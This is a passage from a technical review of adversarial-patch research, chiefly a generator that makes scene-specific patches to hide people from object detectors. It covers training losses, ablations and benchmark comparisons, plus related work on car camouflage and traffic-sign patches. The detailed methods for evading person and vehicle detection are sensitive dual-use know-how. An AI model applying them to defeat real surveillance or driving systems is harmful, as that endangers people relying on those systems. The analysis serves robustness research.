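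The comparison with attacks on randomised defences is also limited as an explanation of collapse. Those attacks optimise one image at a time, and averaging was enough to defeat the defence. If random noise were the only cause of collapse, averaging over more transformations should eventually fix it too. If the shared part leads the generator into a local minimum, more averaging would only lead it there with less noise. One could test this by training the same generator on the attack loss with 1, 4 and 16 transformations per photograph and measuring how much its patches differ between scenes.

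### Weak points in the argument

Hu and colleagues propose the information ratio as a model of the problem but don't measure it. They support it with the PGD results and pictures of the collapsed patches, both of which other models could also explain.

Measuring it would also be harder than the formula suggests. Entropy in bits is well defined for a quantity with separate possible values, like the pixel that gets either brighter or darker. A gradient is continuous, and the usual replacement, differential entropy, depends on the units. In the toy case, treating the scene-specific and random parts as normally distributed gives a mutual information of about 0.007 bits and a differential entropy of 2.05 bits, so the ratio is 0.35%. Those numbers assume that colours run from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 255, every gradient is 255 times smaller, and the differential entropy falls by about 8 bits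 to −5.94, while the mutual information stays the same. The ratio is then negative and so lies below any $\epsilon$, although only the units have changed.

One could avoid negative values by treating gradients as the discrete values a computer stores, but then the ratio depends on the precision. Storing gradients at higher precision raises the entropy but hardly changes the mutual information, so the ratio shrinks.

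A gradient can carry a lot of information about the scene even when the ratio is small. If each of a patch's 196,608 colour values carried 0.007 bits about the scene independently of the others, a single gradient would hold about 1,400 bits, far more than it takes to distinguish 60,000 people. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but we can't tell from the ratio how much lower.

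Another problem is that the ratio refers to the generator's latent vector, not to the scene. If the encoder gives every scene nearly the same latent vector, the mutual information is close to zero however strongly the gradient depends on the scene. A low ratio in a collapsed generator could therefore be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Testing the second premise would require measuring how gradients depend on the photographs themselves.

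Comparing variances would solve most of these problems. One could take many photographs, compute the gradient for the same patch under many random transformations of each, and compare how much the gradients vary between photographs with how much they vary within one. In the toy case, the variance between photographs is a hundredth of the variance within one, and this ratio doesn't depend on the units. The same data would also provide the shared part, which is the overall mean.

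### Perhaps one patch is simply good enough

A simpler explanation for collapse is that the best patch is nearly the same in all scenes, so a well-trained generator outputs nearly the same patch for all of them. Chen and colleagues' three infrared patterns came close to this indoors, where they worked about equally well. Random placement makes this explanation more plausible, because a patch that has to work in many positions can't exploit the details of any one of them.

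Some results suggest that optimising a patch for each image gains little over using a single pattern. On COCO, the generator that Hu and colleagues trained without the blending loss, which produces practically one pattern, left YOLOv5-s at an AP50 of 29.3%. PGD, using 2,048 gradients per image, reached 27.0%, only about two points lower.

Training on the attack loss alone reached 29.3%, but the same network reached 14.9% under the same transformations once training included the blending loss as a residual task. The network can therefore represent better solutions that training on the attack loss alone failed to find. PGD also stopped short of the best solution, so its result of 27.0% is not evidence that scores can't go much lower.

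Training minimises average confidence rather than AP50, so a collapsed generator could in principle be near the optimum for average confidence and still far from the optimum for AP50, as in the earlier examples with thresholds. But a gap of more than 14 points is probably too large for this to be the full explanation.

The second generator may score better because it responds to the scene, or because the blending loss led training to a stronger pattern that suits most scenes, with variations that add little. A simple control would be to give each person the patch generated for someone else, at the same position and size. If AP50 stayed near 14.9%, the generator would have found a better static patch. If it rose towards 29.3%, the match between patch and scene would account for most of the gain.

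## Remedies for noisy gradients and collapse

Averaging more samples reduces the noise in the attack gradient, but not the part of the gradient that all scenes share. Hu and colleagues left the noise in place and trained the generator to also reproduce the part of the image that the patch covers. The gradient of this residual task has almost no randomness and differs from image to image. Adding the task caused exploding gradients and made the balance between the two losses vary by detector, and they added a fix for each problem.

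### One loss with two ends

For a photograph with attack weight λ, the generator's loss is

$$L_{\lambda} = \lambda\, L_{atk} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{rec}$$

$L_{atk}$ is the confidence of the strongest box on the target, and $L_{rec}$ is small when the patch hardly changes the photograph. At λ = 1 only the attack counts, and at λ = 0 the best patch copies whatever lies behind it. The formula and the ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) follow this convention, but one sentence in the paper places the pure attack at λ = 0. That sentence may come from an older convention, since a proof in the supplement also applies λ to reconstruction.

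The name "residual" refers to residual networks such as ResNet, whose skip connections give the gradient a direct path back to the early layers. Hu and colleagues use it because the reconstruction loss gives the gradient a path to the generator's weights that the random transformations don't disturb, though the residual task adds no skip connections.

The reconstruction loss compares the photograph $x$ with the patched photograph $x'$ in two ways:

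$$L_{rec} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,x') + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of two pictures. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from them, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

### Why reconstruction gives every scene its own signal

For a patch pixel of colour $p$ covering a background pixel of colour $x$, the gradient of the squared difference is $2(p-x)$, up to a constant. The random transformation barely affects this gradient, because the program cuts the local image out of the photograph by reversing the rotation and resizing it uses to paste the patch. Each pixel of the local image therefore lines up with the patch pixel that will cover it, so the generator's input already contains the correct reconstruction, whatever the patch's position and angle.

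The invented numbers from the toy case show the difference. There, the attack gradient had a shared part of 1, a scene-specific part of 0.1 or −0.1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the pixel now has colour 0.5 in every scene, over a background of 0.2 in dark scenes and 0.8 in bright ones. The reconstruction gradient is 0.6 in dark scenes and −0.6 in bright ones. Its shared part is zero, and so is its noise. With λ = 0.5, the combined scene-specific part is 0.35 where the two tasks pull the same way and 0.25 where they pull in opposite directions, and the noise falls to 0.5. By the earlier formula, the scene-specific part then stands out from the noise by a factor of ten after

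$$\left(\frac{10\times 0.5}{0.35}\right)^{2}\approx 204 \quad\text{or}\quad \left(\frac{10\times 0.5}{0.25}\right)^{2}=400$$

samples, compared with 10,000 for the attack alone.

The reconstruction loss also forces the encoder to distinguish scenes. If the encoder gave every scene nearly the same latent vector (a list of 512 numbers), the decoder could only output something like an average background, and this loss would stay high. A generator trained only on the attack has no such pressure.

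Most of the new signal, though, trains the generator to copy rather than to attack. For a residual task to be useful, Hu and colleagues require that, for some λ, the gradient of the combined loss carry much more information about the latent vector than the gradient of the attack loss does. Reconstruction surely meets this condition when λ is small. But at λ = 1, the setting an attacker would use, the combined loss is the attack loss, as noisy as before. Any benefit there has to come through the weights, which the network uses for all values of λ.

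The residual task could work by giving scenes different starting points. In the earlier local-minimum example, two scenes shared a mediocre pattern, each had a much better one of its own, and every patch in between was worse. Training on the attack alone takes both scenes to the shared pattern. A generator that has learned to copy starts from two different backgrounds, and as λ rises, its patches move away from those backgrounds towards stronger attacks. Some scenes may then reach a better patch before they reach the shared one. Nothing guarantees this, since the worse patches may lie between a scene's background and its better patch. Hu and colleagues give a similar but less specific account. They write that the residual task encourages the generator to explore the whole space of patches, and they compare it to diffusion models, which learn to restore images from many levels of noise.

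### How training chooses the attack weight

The program sets λ separately for each photograph. In a batch of 32, eight photographs get λ = 0, eight get λ = 1, and the other sixteen get a random value in between. Hu and colleagues took this scheme from AutoML, the automated search for network designs, where training also samples the smallest, the largest and some random settings. Uniform sampling alone would almost never produce exactly 0 or 1. These values matter because λ = 1 is the strongest attack and the program later uses both as reference points.

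The generator receives λ as an input, on the logarithmic scale described earlier, so it can learn a range of patches for each scene. Without this input, the loss would sometimes favor a copy of the background and sometimes an attack for the same photograph, and the network could only learn a compromise.

The average λ under this scheme is 0.5, so the attack loss has half the weight it would have if the whole batch trained at λ = 1. Only a quarter of the photographs train the pure attack, the task on which both generators were tested. If the generator without the residual task used its whole batch for the pure attack, it did worse despite having four times as many examples of that task.

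### The latent penalty

Adding the residual task caused a new problem, exploding gradients. Hu and colleagues tracked the largest gradient of any weight during training. It stayed normal when the network learned only to attack or only to reproduce clean images. When the network learned both, the largest gradient began to grow after about 30,000 steps, roughly 6% of the full training, and kept growing until it was too large for the computer to store. The explosion started in the decoder.

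They call the cause latent evasion. Under noisy feedback, the generator needs many steps to find a new scene-specific patch, during which the latent vectors keep drifting in one direction and getting longer. The decoder limits the colours of the finished patch to valid values, but not the features in its hidden layers. The gradient still exploded when they restricted every entry of the latent vector to values between −2 and 2.

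Their remedy is a penalty on the length of the latent vector $z$, next to the usual smoothness term:

$$L_{reg} = \gamma\,\|z\|_2^2 + \beta\, L_{TV}$$

The gradient of the first term is $2\gamma z$, so the penalty pulls a vector back harder the further it is from the centre. Hu and colleagues compare the penalty to batch normalisation, which stabilises training by keeping a network's internal signals in a manageable range. The table gives AP50 on COCO at λ = 1 for three ways of treating the latent vector. The VAE prior is the penalty from variational autoencoders described earlier.

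| Treatment of the latent vector | Residual task | YOLOv5-s | YOLOv8-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| None | Yes | Gradient exploded | Gradient exploded |
| VAE prior | No | 19.0% | 45.0% |
| VAE prior | Yes | 17.7% | Gradient exploded |
| Penalty on length | No | 22.8% | 40.8% |
| Penalty on length | Yes | 14.9% | 26.0% |

Without the residual task, the penalty makes almost no difference. When the task is included, only the length penalty leads to successful training against both detectors. Its weight $\gamma$ hardly matters, since values of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 gave an AP50 of 14.3%, 14.1% and 14.0% on YOLOv5-s. A very weak penalty therefore seems to be enough, and the problem looks more like a slow drift than a strong force.

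The training program also skips any step that produces an infinite or undefined gradient, and it normalises the gradient at the patch to keep it from vanishing before it reaches the generator.

### The skewness controller

The two losses also differ in size. The attack loss lies between 0 and 1. The reconstruction loss covers the whole photograph, and the patch is only a small part of it. If a patch fills 1% of the picture and every pixel in it is wrong by 0.5, the squared error over the whole picture is only 0.0025. The reconstruction loss therefore needs an additional weight α:

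$$L_{\lambda} = \lambda\, L_{atk} + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\, L_{rec}$$

The right α depends on the detector, because some detectors give way to small changes and others don't. To avoid tuning it by hand each time, Hu and colleagues let the program adjust it during training, using the skewness of the reconstruction loss. Skewness measures how lopsided a set of numbers is. It is negative when a tail of unusually low values outweighs the high ones, and positive in the opposite case. The program treats the following number as if it were a gradient for α:

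$$\nabla\alpha = \varsigma - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{L_{rec}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{3}\right]$$

Here $\varsigma$ is the target skewness, normally zero, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reconstruction loss over the photographs with λ = 0 or λ = 1. These two groups show how low and how high the loss can get, and the photographs with values of λ in between determine the sign.

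With invented numbers, let the reconstruction loss be 0 at λ = 0, 2 at λ = 1, and 0.5 for all photographs in between, whose patches therefore stay close to the background. Then $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. The cubes are −1 for a quarter of the batch, 1 for another quarter and −0.125 for the remaining half, so they average −0.0625. This makes $\nabla\alpha$ 0.0625, and a step of gradient descent lowers α. Reconstruction then counts for less, and the patches in between attack more. If their loss were 1.5 instead, α would rise. α settles when these patches lie about halfway between a copy of the background and a full attack.

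In five training runs against YOLOv5-s, α started at 1, 10 or 100 and always ended between 30 and 37. AP50 at λ = 1 was between 14.0% and 15.5%, so the controller removes the need to guess a starting value. At λ = 0.5, AP50 varied more, from 32.0% to 38.5%, and in a separate test with the same target skewness it was 43.8%. So the strongest attack is fairly reproducible, but an intermediate λ doesn't correspond to a fixed strength.

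Hu and colleagues also trained with target skewnesses of −1 and 1. At λ = 1 against YOLOv8-n, the neutral target gave the strongest attack, with an AP50 of 26.0%, compared with 29.4% for −1 and 32.9% for 1. Against YOLOv5-s, the neutral target and the target of 1 tied at 14.9%, and the target of −1 gave 16.8%.

The target had a much larger effect at λ = 0.5, where AP50 on YOLOv5-s was 50.3% with a target of −1 and 24.2% with a target of 1. Most of this difference arises because changing the target also changes the effect of a given λ. Both generators could make patches of about equal strength and visibility, but at different values of λ. Visibility was measured with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. At an SSIM of 0.9921, AP50 was 24.2% with a target of 1 and λ = 0.5, and 25.7% with a target of −1 and λ = 0.8.

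### How much the residual task improves the attack

The ablation of the residual task compares generators with and without it, all at λ = 1 on COCO. "Usual" means the mild transformations described earlier, which keep the patch near the middle of the person's box.

| Detector | Transformations | AP50 without | AP50 with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-m | Usual | 8.2% | 6.2% | 24% |
| YOLOv5-s | Usual | 22.8% | 14.9% | 35% |
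| YOLOv8-n | Usual | 40.8% | 26.0% | 36% |
| YOLOv5-m | Usual | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37% |
| Faster R-CNN | Usual | 65.6% | 26.3% | 60% |
| YOLOv5-s | Position varies more | 33.0% | 28.5% | 14% |
| YOLOv5-s | Size varies more | 22.4% | 17.2% | 23% |
| YOLOv5-s | Tilts up to 30 degrees | 31.7% | 19.9% | 37% |

The 22.8% for YOLOv5-s replaces the 29.3% in an earlier version of the paper. The change moves the collapsed generator from about two points behind PGD with 2,048 gradients per image to about four points ahead. It also shrinks the residual task's gain on this detector from more than 14 points to 8, which makes it harder to rule out that the collapsed generator was close to the best average confidence and only scored badly on AP50.

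The less the collapsed generator achieved against a detector, the more the residual task added, in points and as a percentage. Hu and colleagues observe that the gain is larger against large detectors that are hard to attack, and suggest that such models may have a greater variety of weaknesses. But size fits the table less well. By their count, YOLOv3-m has 62 million parameters, the most of the five detectors, and shows the smallest gain. YOLOv8-n has 3 million, the fewest, and its gain is about the same as that of YOLOv5-m, which has 21 million.

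The gain was smallest where the patch's position varied more. Hu and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty, which leaves the generator less information to use. This agrees with the earlier inequality about the value of an observation.

If this explanation of collapse is right, the residual task should help less without random transformations, because most of the noise should be gone. The earlier version of the paper includes a test with fixed position, size and angle, in which the residual task still lowered AP50 from 16.0% to 9.7%, a reduction of about 40%. The residual task therefore seems to do more than compensate for the noise of random placement, perhaps by forcing scene information into the latent vector. However, AP01, which also counts weaker detections, rose from 21.6% to 23.7%. The attack pushed more people below the 50% threshold but suppressed the remaining weak detections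 slightly less well.

Since the idea came from residual networks, Hu and colleagues also tested whether ordinary skip connections, which let a signal bypass some of the decoder's layers, would have the same effect. They removed either all of these connections or only those that pass the latent vector directly to later layers, and trained each version with and without the residual task.

| Decoder | Residual task | YOLOv5-s | YOLOv8-n |
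|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | No | 18.6% | 49.4% |
| No skip connections | Yes | 17.1% | 31.3% |
| No connections from the latent vector | No | 22.0% | 44.0% |
| No connections from the latent vector | Yes | 17.7% | 27.1% |
| All connections | No | 22.8% | 40.8% |
| All connections | Yes | 14.9% | 26.0% |

Without the residual task, adding all the skip connections weakened the attack on YOLOv5-s by four points and strengthened the attack on YOLOv8-n by nearly nine. The residual task improved every decoder on both detectors, by up to 18 points, but the decoder without skip connections gained only 1.5 points on YOLOv5-s. On YOLOv5-s, the best generator without the residual task (18.6%) was less than one point behind the weakest one with it (17.7%), so the choice of decoder matters about as much as the residual task. On YOLOv8-n, every generator with the residual task beat every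 generator without it by more than eight points.

### The same remedy in another generator

To check whether the residual task's success depended on a detail of the network it was designed for, Hu and colleagues added it to GDPA, Li and Ji's patch generator, which also chooses where to put the patch. They attacked a face classifier and measured the attack success rate on validation images.

| Passes through the training data | GDPA | Gain in points | GDPA with residual task |
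|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 53.8 | 58.9% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 64.6 | 70.8% |
| 4 | 20.9% | 56.9 | 77.8% |
| 25 | 57.1% | 31.1 | 88.2% |
| 50 | 42.3% | 45.7 | 88.0% |
| 100 | 78.9% | 9.7 | 88.6% |

With the residual task, GDPA did better after four passes than plain GDPA did after 25, and nearly as well as plain GDPA did after 100. Plain GDPA was also less steady, dropping almost 15 points between the 25th and 50th passes. It finished well above its earlier scores, so the ten-point gap might have narrowed further with more training. The residual task clearly saves training time for this generator, but it is less certain whether it also improves the final result. GDPA also receives the exact image that the classifier will process, so this experiment doesn't test it under the incomplete observations that a physical attacker has.

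Hu and colleagues examined their generator's latent vectors for signs that it responds to the scene. They labelled each vector by the style of the patch it produced and mapped the vectors with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. The styles formed distinct clusters, and vectors that lay close together belonged to photographs with similar poses, clothing colours or areas of bare skin. With the residual task, the patches also looked clearly different from person to person, including at λ = 1.

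These pictures show that the generator no longer makes the same patch for everyone. The clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because the method searches for directions that separate the labels it was given. Different patches also aren't necessarily better. The swap test proposed in the previous section would settle whether the variation helps, and the ablations by Hu and colleagues don't replace it.

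### Conflicting views of one texture

Researchers who optimise a single texture for a whole vehicle also have to combine conflicting gradients. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) optimise the paintwork of a simulated car against YOLOv3, using 20,000 pictures from the CARLA driving simulator taken at different angles and distances. They correct the gradient in two ways, each for a different problem.

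The first problem is that distant views say little about the texture. A car 15 metres away covers about a ninth as many pixels as one 5 metres away, and only the points of the texture that appear in a pixel receive a gradient. A distant view therefore changes scattered points and leaves their neighbours as they were. Liang and colleagues give each point without a gradient the gradient of the nearest point that has one:

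$$g(u)=\begin{cases} g(v) & \text{if } \|u-v\|\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the nearest sampled point to $u$, and $\tau$ is the largest distance allowed. If $\tau$ is too large, the gradient spreads to areas where it doesn't belong and the attack gets weaker. The effect resembles that of Bagley and colleagues' superpixels, because neighbouring points move together and the pattern can't depend on single pixels.

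The other problem concerns views from different angles. If two views call for similar changes, their gradients add up to an unnecessarily large step, and if they call for opposite changes, the gradients cancel. Liang and colleagues sort the views in a batch by loss, so that the view in which the detector still sees the car best comes first. From each later gradient they then subtract everything that points along the gradients before it:

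$$g_i^{\perp}=g_i-\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\|g_j^{\perp}\|^{2}}\,g_j^{\perp}$$

The update is the average of the orthogonalised gradients. Suppose that the texture has only two values, and that the view with the higher loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the other view (−0.8, 0.6). The plain average is (0.1, 0.3), since the gradients nearly cancel in the first value. The subtraction turns the second gradient into (0, 0.6), and the average becomes (0.5, 0.3), which is a much better step for the view with the higher loss. But the dot product of this update with the other view's original gradient is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.22, so the step raises that view's loss. The plain average would have improved both views slightly. Orthogonalisation thus favours the harder view wherever the two overlap, rather than reconciling them, and the order of the views changes over many steps as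 their losses do.

Their ablation measures the detector's AP for the car. An unmodified car scores 90.2% on YOLOv3 and 95.7% on Faster R-CNN. They optimised the texture only against YOLOv3.

| Method | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 11.75% | 40.95% |
| Spreading gradients to neighbouring points | 3.45% | 18.33% |
| Orthogonalising across views | 8.63% | 31.63% |
| Both | 2.16% | 14.57% |

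Spreading the gradient accounts for most of the improvement on both detectors. It lengthens each optimisation step by 18%, and orthogonalisation adds less than 5%. Without either correction, the method still slightly outperformed the strongest earlier camouflage it was compared with, which scored 13.2% on YOLOv3. Liang and colleagues also printed the texture on 1:24 scale models and found the detector harder to fool than in the simulator.

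Neither correction removes random noise or involves a generator, and both produce one fixed texture for all conditions. Orthogonalisation does, however, act on the part that a set of gradients shares, and that part causes collapse. In the toy case without its noise, the gradient is (1, 0.1) in one scene and (1, −0.1) in another, where the first number is the shared part. Subtracting the second gradient's overlap with the first leaves about (0.02, −0.20), so its shared part falls from ten times the size of its scene-specific part to a tenth. Applying the same step to the patches in a batch might weaken the pull towards one pattern. The effect would be smaller with real gradients, because noise would hide much of the overlap. Applying the step to the generator's weights would also require a separate gradient for every photograph, which means storing nearly a billion numbers for 29 million parameters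 and a batch of 32.

### A sign generator without a discriminator

GAN training has its own instability because the generator and the discriminator compete. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue against using a GAN to make patches for traffic signs. Their patch is a thin ring along the edge of the sign, which leaves the number or symbol in the middle visible. They write that fooling the classifier conflicts with producing images realistic enough to pass the discriminator, that a patch with a fixed shape and place leaves little room to do both, and that training converges slowly.

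Their generator is a U-Net, an encoder and decoder with direct connections between layers of the same resolution, so that fine detail can bypass the narrow middle of the network. It receives the image of the sign, a mask of the ring, random noise, and a texture sample that the program averages from several pieces of the ring. It doesn't draw the patch from nothing but outputs a correction to the texture sample. Fixed losses take the discriminator's place:

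$$L = L_{adv} + \lambda_1 L_{colour} + g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2 L_{texture}$$

$L_{adv}$ is the classifier's score for the correct sign, and $\Delta E$ is the difference in average colour between the patch and its surroundings, on a scale that approximates human perception. The function $g$ gates the texture loss. It is about 0.02 when $\Delta E$ is 13, exactly 0.5 at 12 and about 0.98 at 11, so the texture loss has almost no influence until the colours roughly match. The texture loss also grows gradually over the first 600 steps. Hu and colleagues instead train reconstruction from the first step and give it half of the total weight, before the adjustment by α.

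Ji and colleagues use expectation over transformation to reduce random noise in the gradients. For each image, they average the attack loss over four random combinations of rotation, size and lighting. This halves the noise if the samples are independent, but requires four times as many classifier runs. They call four a compromise between robustness and computing time.

To prevent mode collapse, in the GAN sense of a lack of variety, they add random noise to the input so that the generator can make different patches for the same sign. But nothing in the loss rewards variety, so the network could learn to ignore the noise. Random differences are also no use to an attacker, who gains only from differences that follow the scene. The design probably protects against collapse to one patch by taking the texture sample from the sign itself, so the finished patch differs from sign to sign even if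 the network's correction is always the same. The colour and texture losses also compare the patch with the sign that the network receives, which gives the network a signal tied to its input, much like the residual task.

Of the methods from outside *DynamicPAE*, this one comes closest to a scene-conditioned generator, because the network takes an image and produces a patch for it in one pass. But it attacks four classifiers that receive cropped signs, not detectors. In the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed the generated signs on A4 paper, so each was a static patch, and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The prints fooled the classifier used to optimise them 78.3% of the time, and the other three between 43% and 52%.

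On digital images, the attack's best success rate during 100 passes of training was between 80% and 92%, depending on the classifier. Ji and colleagues don't compare the U-Net with a GAN of the same size, so it's unclear whether leaving out the discriminator helped. In the AdvGAN experiments described earlier, a discriminator strengthened the attack, though AdvGAN could change every pixel rather than only a ring. The traffic-sign ablation varies only the ring's width. The attack grew stronger as the width increased from 2% to 4% to 6% of the image's shorter side, but Ji and colleagues chose 4% because the widest ring covered too much of the sign.

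## How generated and static patches compare in digital tests

The main evidence on whether a generator beats a static patch is a purely digital benchmark by Hu and colleagues, which tests their generator, three static methods and per-image PGD on the same people in the same photographs. The ablations don't test this because they compare versions of one generator with each other.

### The set-up

The task is to hide people from a detector in photographs from COCO and Inria. From COCO, Hu and colleagues kept only bounding boxes that cover at least 1/36 of the picture and don't mark a crowd, which left about 60,000 for training and 2,500 for testing. They used all of Inria's boxes, about 1,200 for training and 300 for testing. The program attacks one person at a time. It places a patch on each person ten times, with a new random position, size and angle each time, and ignores detections of anyone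 else in the picture.

An Inria score therefore covers about 3,000 trials but only 300 people, and the number of people limits its precision. If we treat AP as a simple proportion, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points with 300 people and 0.9 points with 2,500. A gap of three or four points on Inria could easily be due to chance.

The patches measure 4% to 6% of the person's box, apparently by area. A patch of plain noise lowers SSIM, the similarity score, by about 0.011 on COCO, roughly as expected if the patch covered 1% of the picture, or 5% of a person who fills a fifth of it. On the smallest people in the test, such a patch measures about 24 by 24 pixels in a picture 640 pixels square, a common input size for YOLO models, so resizing removes most of the detail in the generator's 256 by 256 output.

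The six victim detectors are YOLOv3-m, YOLOv5-s, YOLOv5-m, YOLOv8-n, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR-L. The static methods are T-SEA, the GAN patch by Hu, Kung and colleagues, and CAP, which optimises against unfavourable camera processing. PGD runs for 2,048 steps on each image. The paper first appeared in December 2024, and a later version added RT-DETR-L and CAP. The main comparison is white-box, so each method trains against the detector used to test it.

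The set-up puts the generator at a disadvantage in two ways. The generator was trained only on COCO, even for the tests on Inria, while the static methods were trained on whichever dataset the test used. It also ran with an attack weight of 0.8 instead of 1, which weakens the attack somewhat so that the patch blends in better.

### The headline result

The generator lowered AP50 by an average of 58.8 points across the benchmark. Hu and colleagues report this as 2.07 times the drop from existing methods, a comparison with T-SEA, whose average drop works out at 28.4 points. They also report that the generator's drop was 1.3 times that of PGD, which implies a drop of about 45 points for PGD.

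The table gives AP50 for two of the detectors that were hardest for static patches.

| Detector and test set | No patch | T-SEA | GAN patch | Generator, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-m, COCO | 91.9% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 11.6% |
| YOLOv3-m, Inria | 93.7% | 77.4% | 64.0% | 8.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 92.0% | 83.1% | 75.3% | 38.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, Inria | 94.4% | 60.1% | 83.4% | 23.5% |

In these four tests, the generator lowered AP50 by an average of 72.4 points and T-SEA lowered it by 20.9, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio over the whole benchmark is 2.07, so the generator's lead must be smaller elsewhere. If the benchmark average weights all twelve detector-dataset pairs equally, the ratio for the other eight is about 1.6.

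T-SEA is also not always the strongest static method, since it beats the GAN patch in only one of the four tests. An attacker with white-box access would try several static methods and keep the best patch. The better of the T-SEA and GAN patches in each test lowers AP50 by 26.7 points on average, and using it as the baseline reduces the ratio in these tests from 3.5 to 2.7. The overall figure of 2.07 would also fall, by an amount that depends on how often another static method beat T-SEA.

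The results were closer on YOLOv5-s. On COCO, the best static patch lowered AP50 from 79.0% to 39.3%, PGD to 27.0%, and the generator to 22.5%. PGD's results also fell between those of the static patches and the generator on Faster R-CNN, where it lowered AP50 to 47.8% on COCO and 36.9% on Inria, and on YOLOv3-m, where it lowered AP50 to 30.6% on Inria.

The size of the lead depends less on the confidence cut-off for Faster R-CNN than for YOLOv5-s. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 1% raises Faster R-CNN's AP against the generator's patches only from 38.3% to 39.8%, so nearly everybody who escaped detection at 50% also escaped at 1%. The same change nearly doubles YOLOv5-s's AP, from 22.5% to 42.0%, so a system that acts on weak detections would still find many of the people YOLOv5-s missed at 50%.

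### How much of the lead comes from observing the scene

The generated and static patches in the benchmark also differ in their training programs, losses and amounts of optimisation. The generator could therefore do better because it responds to the scene or because it was trained better. The ablation helps to separate these explanations, because a generator trained without the residual task produces nearly the same patch for everyone.

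Let $T$ be the AP50 that the best tested static patch leaves, $C$ the AP50 with the collapsed generator, and $G$ the AP50 with the full generator. The total lead then splits into two parts:

$$T-G=(T-C)+(C-G)$$

If the collapsed generator shows everybody the same patch, the part $T-C$ cannot come from observing the scene. It measures how far the tested static patches fall short of another possible static patch. The part $C-G$ is an upper limit on what observing the scene contributes, because the best possible single patch, with a score of $S$, must do at least as well as the collapsed generator's patch, so $S\le C$ and $S-G\le C-G$.

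The table applies this to three detectors on COCO. Both generators ran at λ = 1 because static patches don't sacrifice attack strength to blend in. For YOLOv3-m, the static score is the better of the T-SEA and GAN patch scores.

| Detector | Static patch ($T$) | Collapsed generator ($C$) | Full generator ($G$) | Share of the lead before adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-m | 65.9% | 8.2% | 6.2% | 97% |
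| YOLOv5-s | 39.3% | 22.8% | 14.9% | 68% |
| Faster R-CNN | 75.3% | 65.6% | 26.3% | 20% |

On YOLOv5-s, 16.5 of the 24.4 points are the difference between two nearly fixed patterns, and at most 7.9 points come from adapting to the scene. The most extreme case is YOLOv3-m, where the collapsed generator beats the static methods by nearly 58 points and the full generator adds two more. The benchmark reports its largest win over static patches on this detector, but very little of that win seems to come from adapting to the scene.

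On Faster R-CNN, by contrast, most of the generator's lead over the best static patch may come from observing the scene. Only 9.7 points of the lead are there before any adaptation, which leaves up to 39.3 points for adapting to the scene. PGD, which optimises a patch for each picture, provides separate evidence that scenes matter on this detector. It left AP50 at 47.8%, which is 27.5 points lower than the best static patch and 17.8 points lower than the collapsed generator, even though PGD had not converged in the tests on other detectors. If one pattern were nearly as good as the best patch for each picture, PGD should not have gained so much. On YOLOv5-s, PGD did slightly worse than the collapsed generator, with an AP50 of 27.0% against 22.8%.

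These limits are loose, probably especially on Faster R-CNN. Training on the attack loss alone did poorly there, so a much better single patch may exist, and the residual task could have led the full generator to it. On YOLOv5-s, the ablations suggest a tighter limit. A decoder without skip connections, also trained without the residual task, reached 18.6%. If that generator had also collapsed, observing the scene contributes at most 3.7 points.

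The split also depends on the version of the paper. With the earlier version's figure of 29.3% for the collapsed generator on YOLOv5-s, only 41% of the lead would exist before adaptation.

Another weakness is that a collapsed generator isn't quite a static patch, since the faint differences between its patches could carry useful information about the scene. Hu and colleagues also showed the near-identical patches only for YOLOv5. On YOLOv3-m, the attack loss alone may have been enough to make the generator adapt to the scene, in which case the 58 points would be partly due to adaptation. One could test this easily by pasting a single patch from the collapsed generator onto every person. If AP50 barely rose, the generator had produced a strong static patch that the static methods in the benchmark failed to find.

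Training data may also explain some of the difference between $T$ and $C$. The static methods and the generator were all trained on COCO for the tests in this table, but Hu and colleagues ran T-SEA in its own framework, which augments the photographs in its own way. The collapsed generator and the T-SEA patch were therefore probably trained on different versions of the data, and they certainly had different losses.

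### Where other methods match or beat the generator

When the position, size and angle of the patch are fixed, PGD beats the generator after only 32 steps. Hu and colleagues remark that this setting is closer to a digital attack, which is fair, because nobody can hold a patch perfectly still. But the result also means that, apart from speed, the generator's advantage over PGD is limited to coping with random transformations. An attacker who knew exactly where the patch would appear and what the victim's camera would record would need the generator only for its speed. Even the speed gap is modest here, since 32 steps of PGD take about 0.14 seconds per patch in batches of 32 images.

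According to Hu and colleagues, T-SEA was comparable to the generator in only one configuration, against YOLOv5-m on Inria. The generator was at a disadvantage because it was trained on COCO and used an attack weight of 0.8, but T-SEA was trained on only about 1,200 Inria boxes, compared with the generator's 60,000 from COCO. Inria shows mostly upright pedestrians, while COCO contains people in all kinds of poses and settings, so a single pattern may work better on Inria. T-SEA's results against Faster R-CNN fit this idea, with a drop of 34.3 points on Inria and 8.9 on COCO, but the GAN patch shows the opposite, with drops of 11.0 and 16.8.

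The generator's lead also disappears when the attacker optimises on a small surrogate detector and then attacks others. An attacker who lacks the victim's weights would often be in this position, since small YOLO models are easy to obtain and fast to train against. The lead probably disappears because a generator can learn the particular weaknesses of the detector it trains on, scene by scene, and a small detector's weaknesses may not carry over to a larger one. A static pattern has to work for everybody, which might push it towards weaknesses that many detectors share. The white-box average of 58.8 points is therefore a poor guide to how well a generator would work against a detector whose weights are secret.

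### Training time, cost per patch and the attack weight

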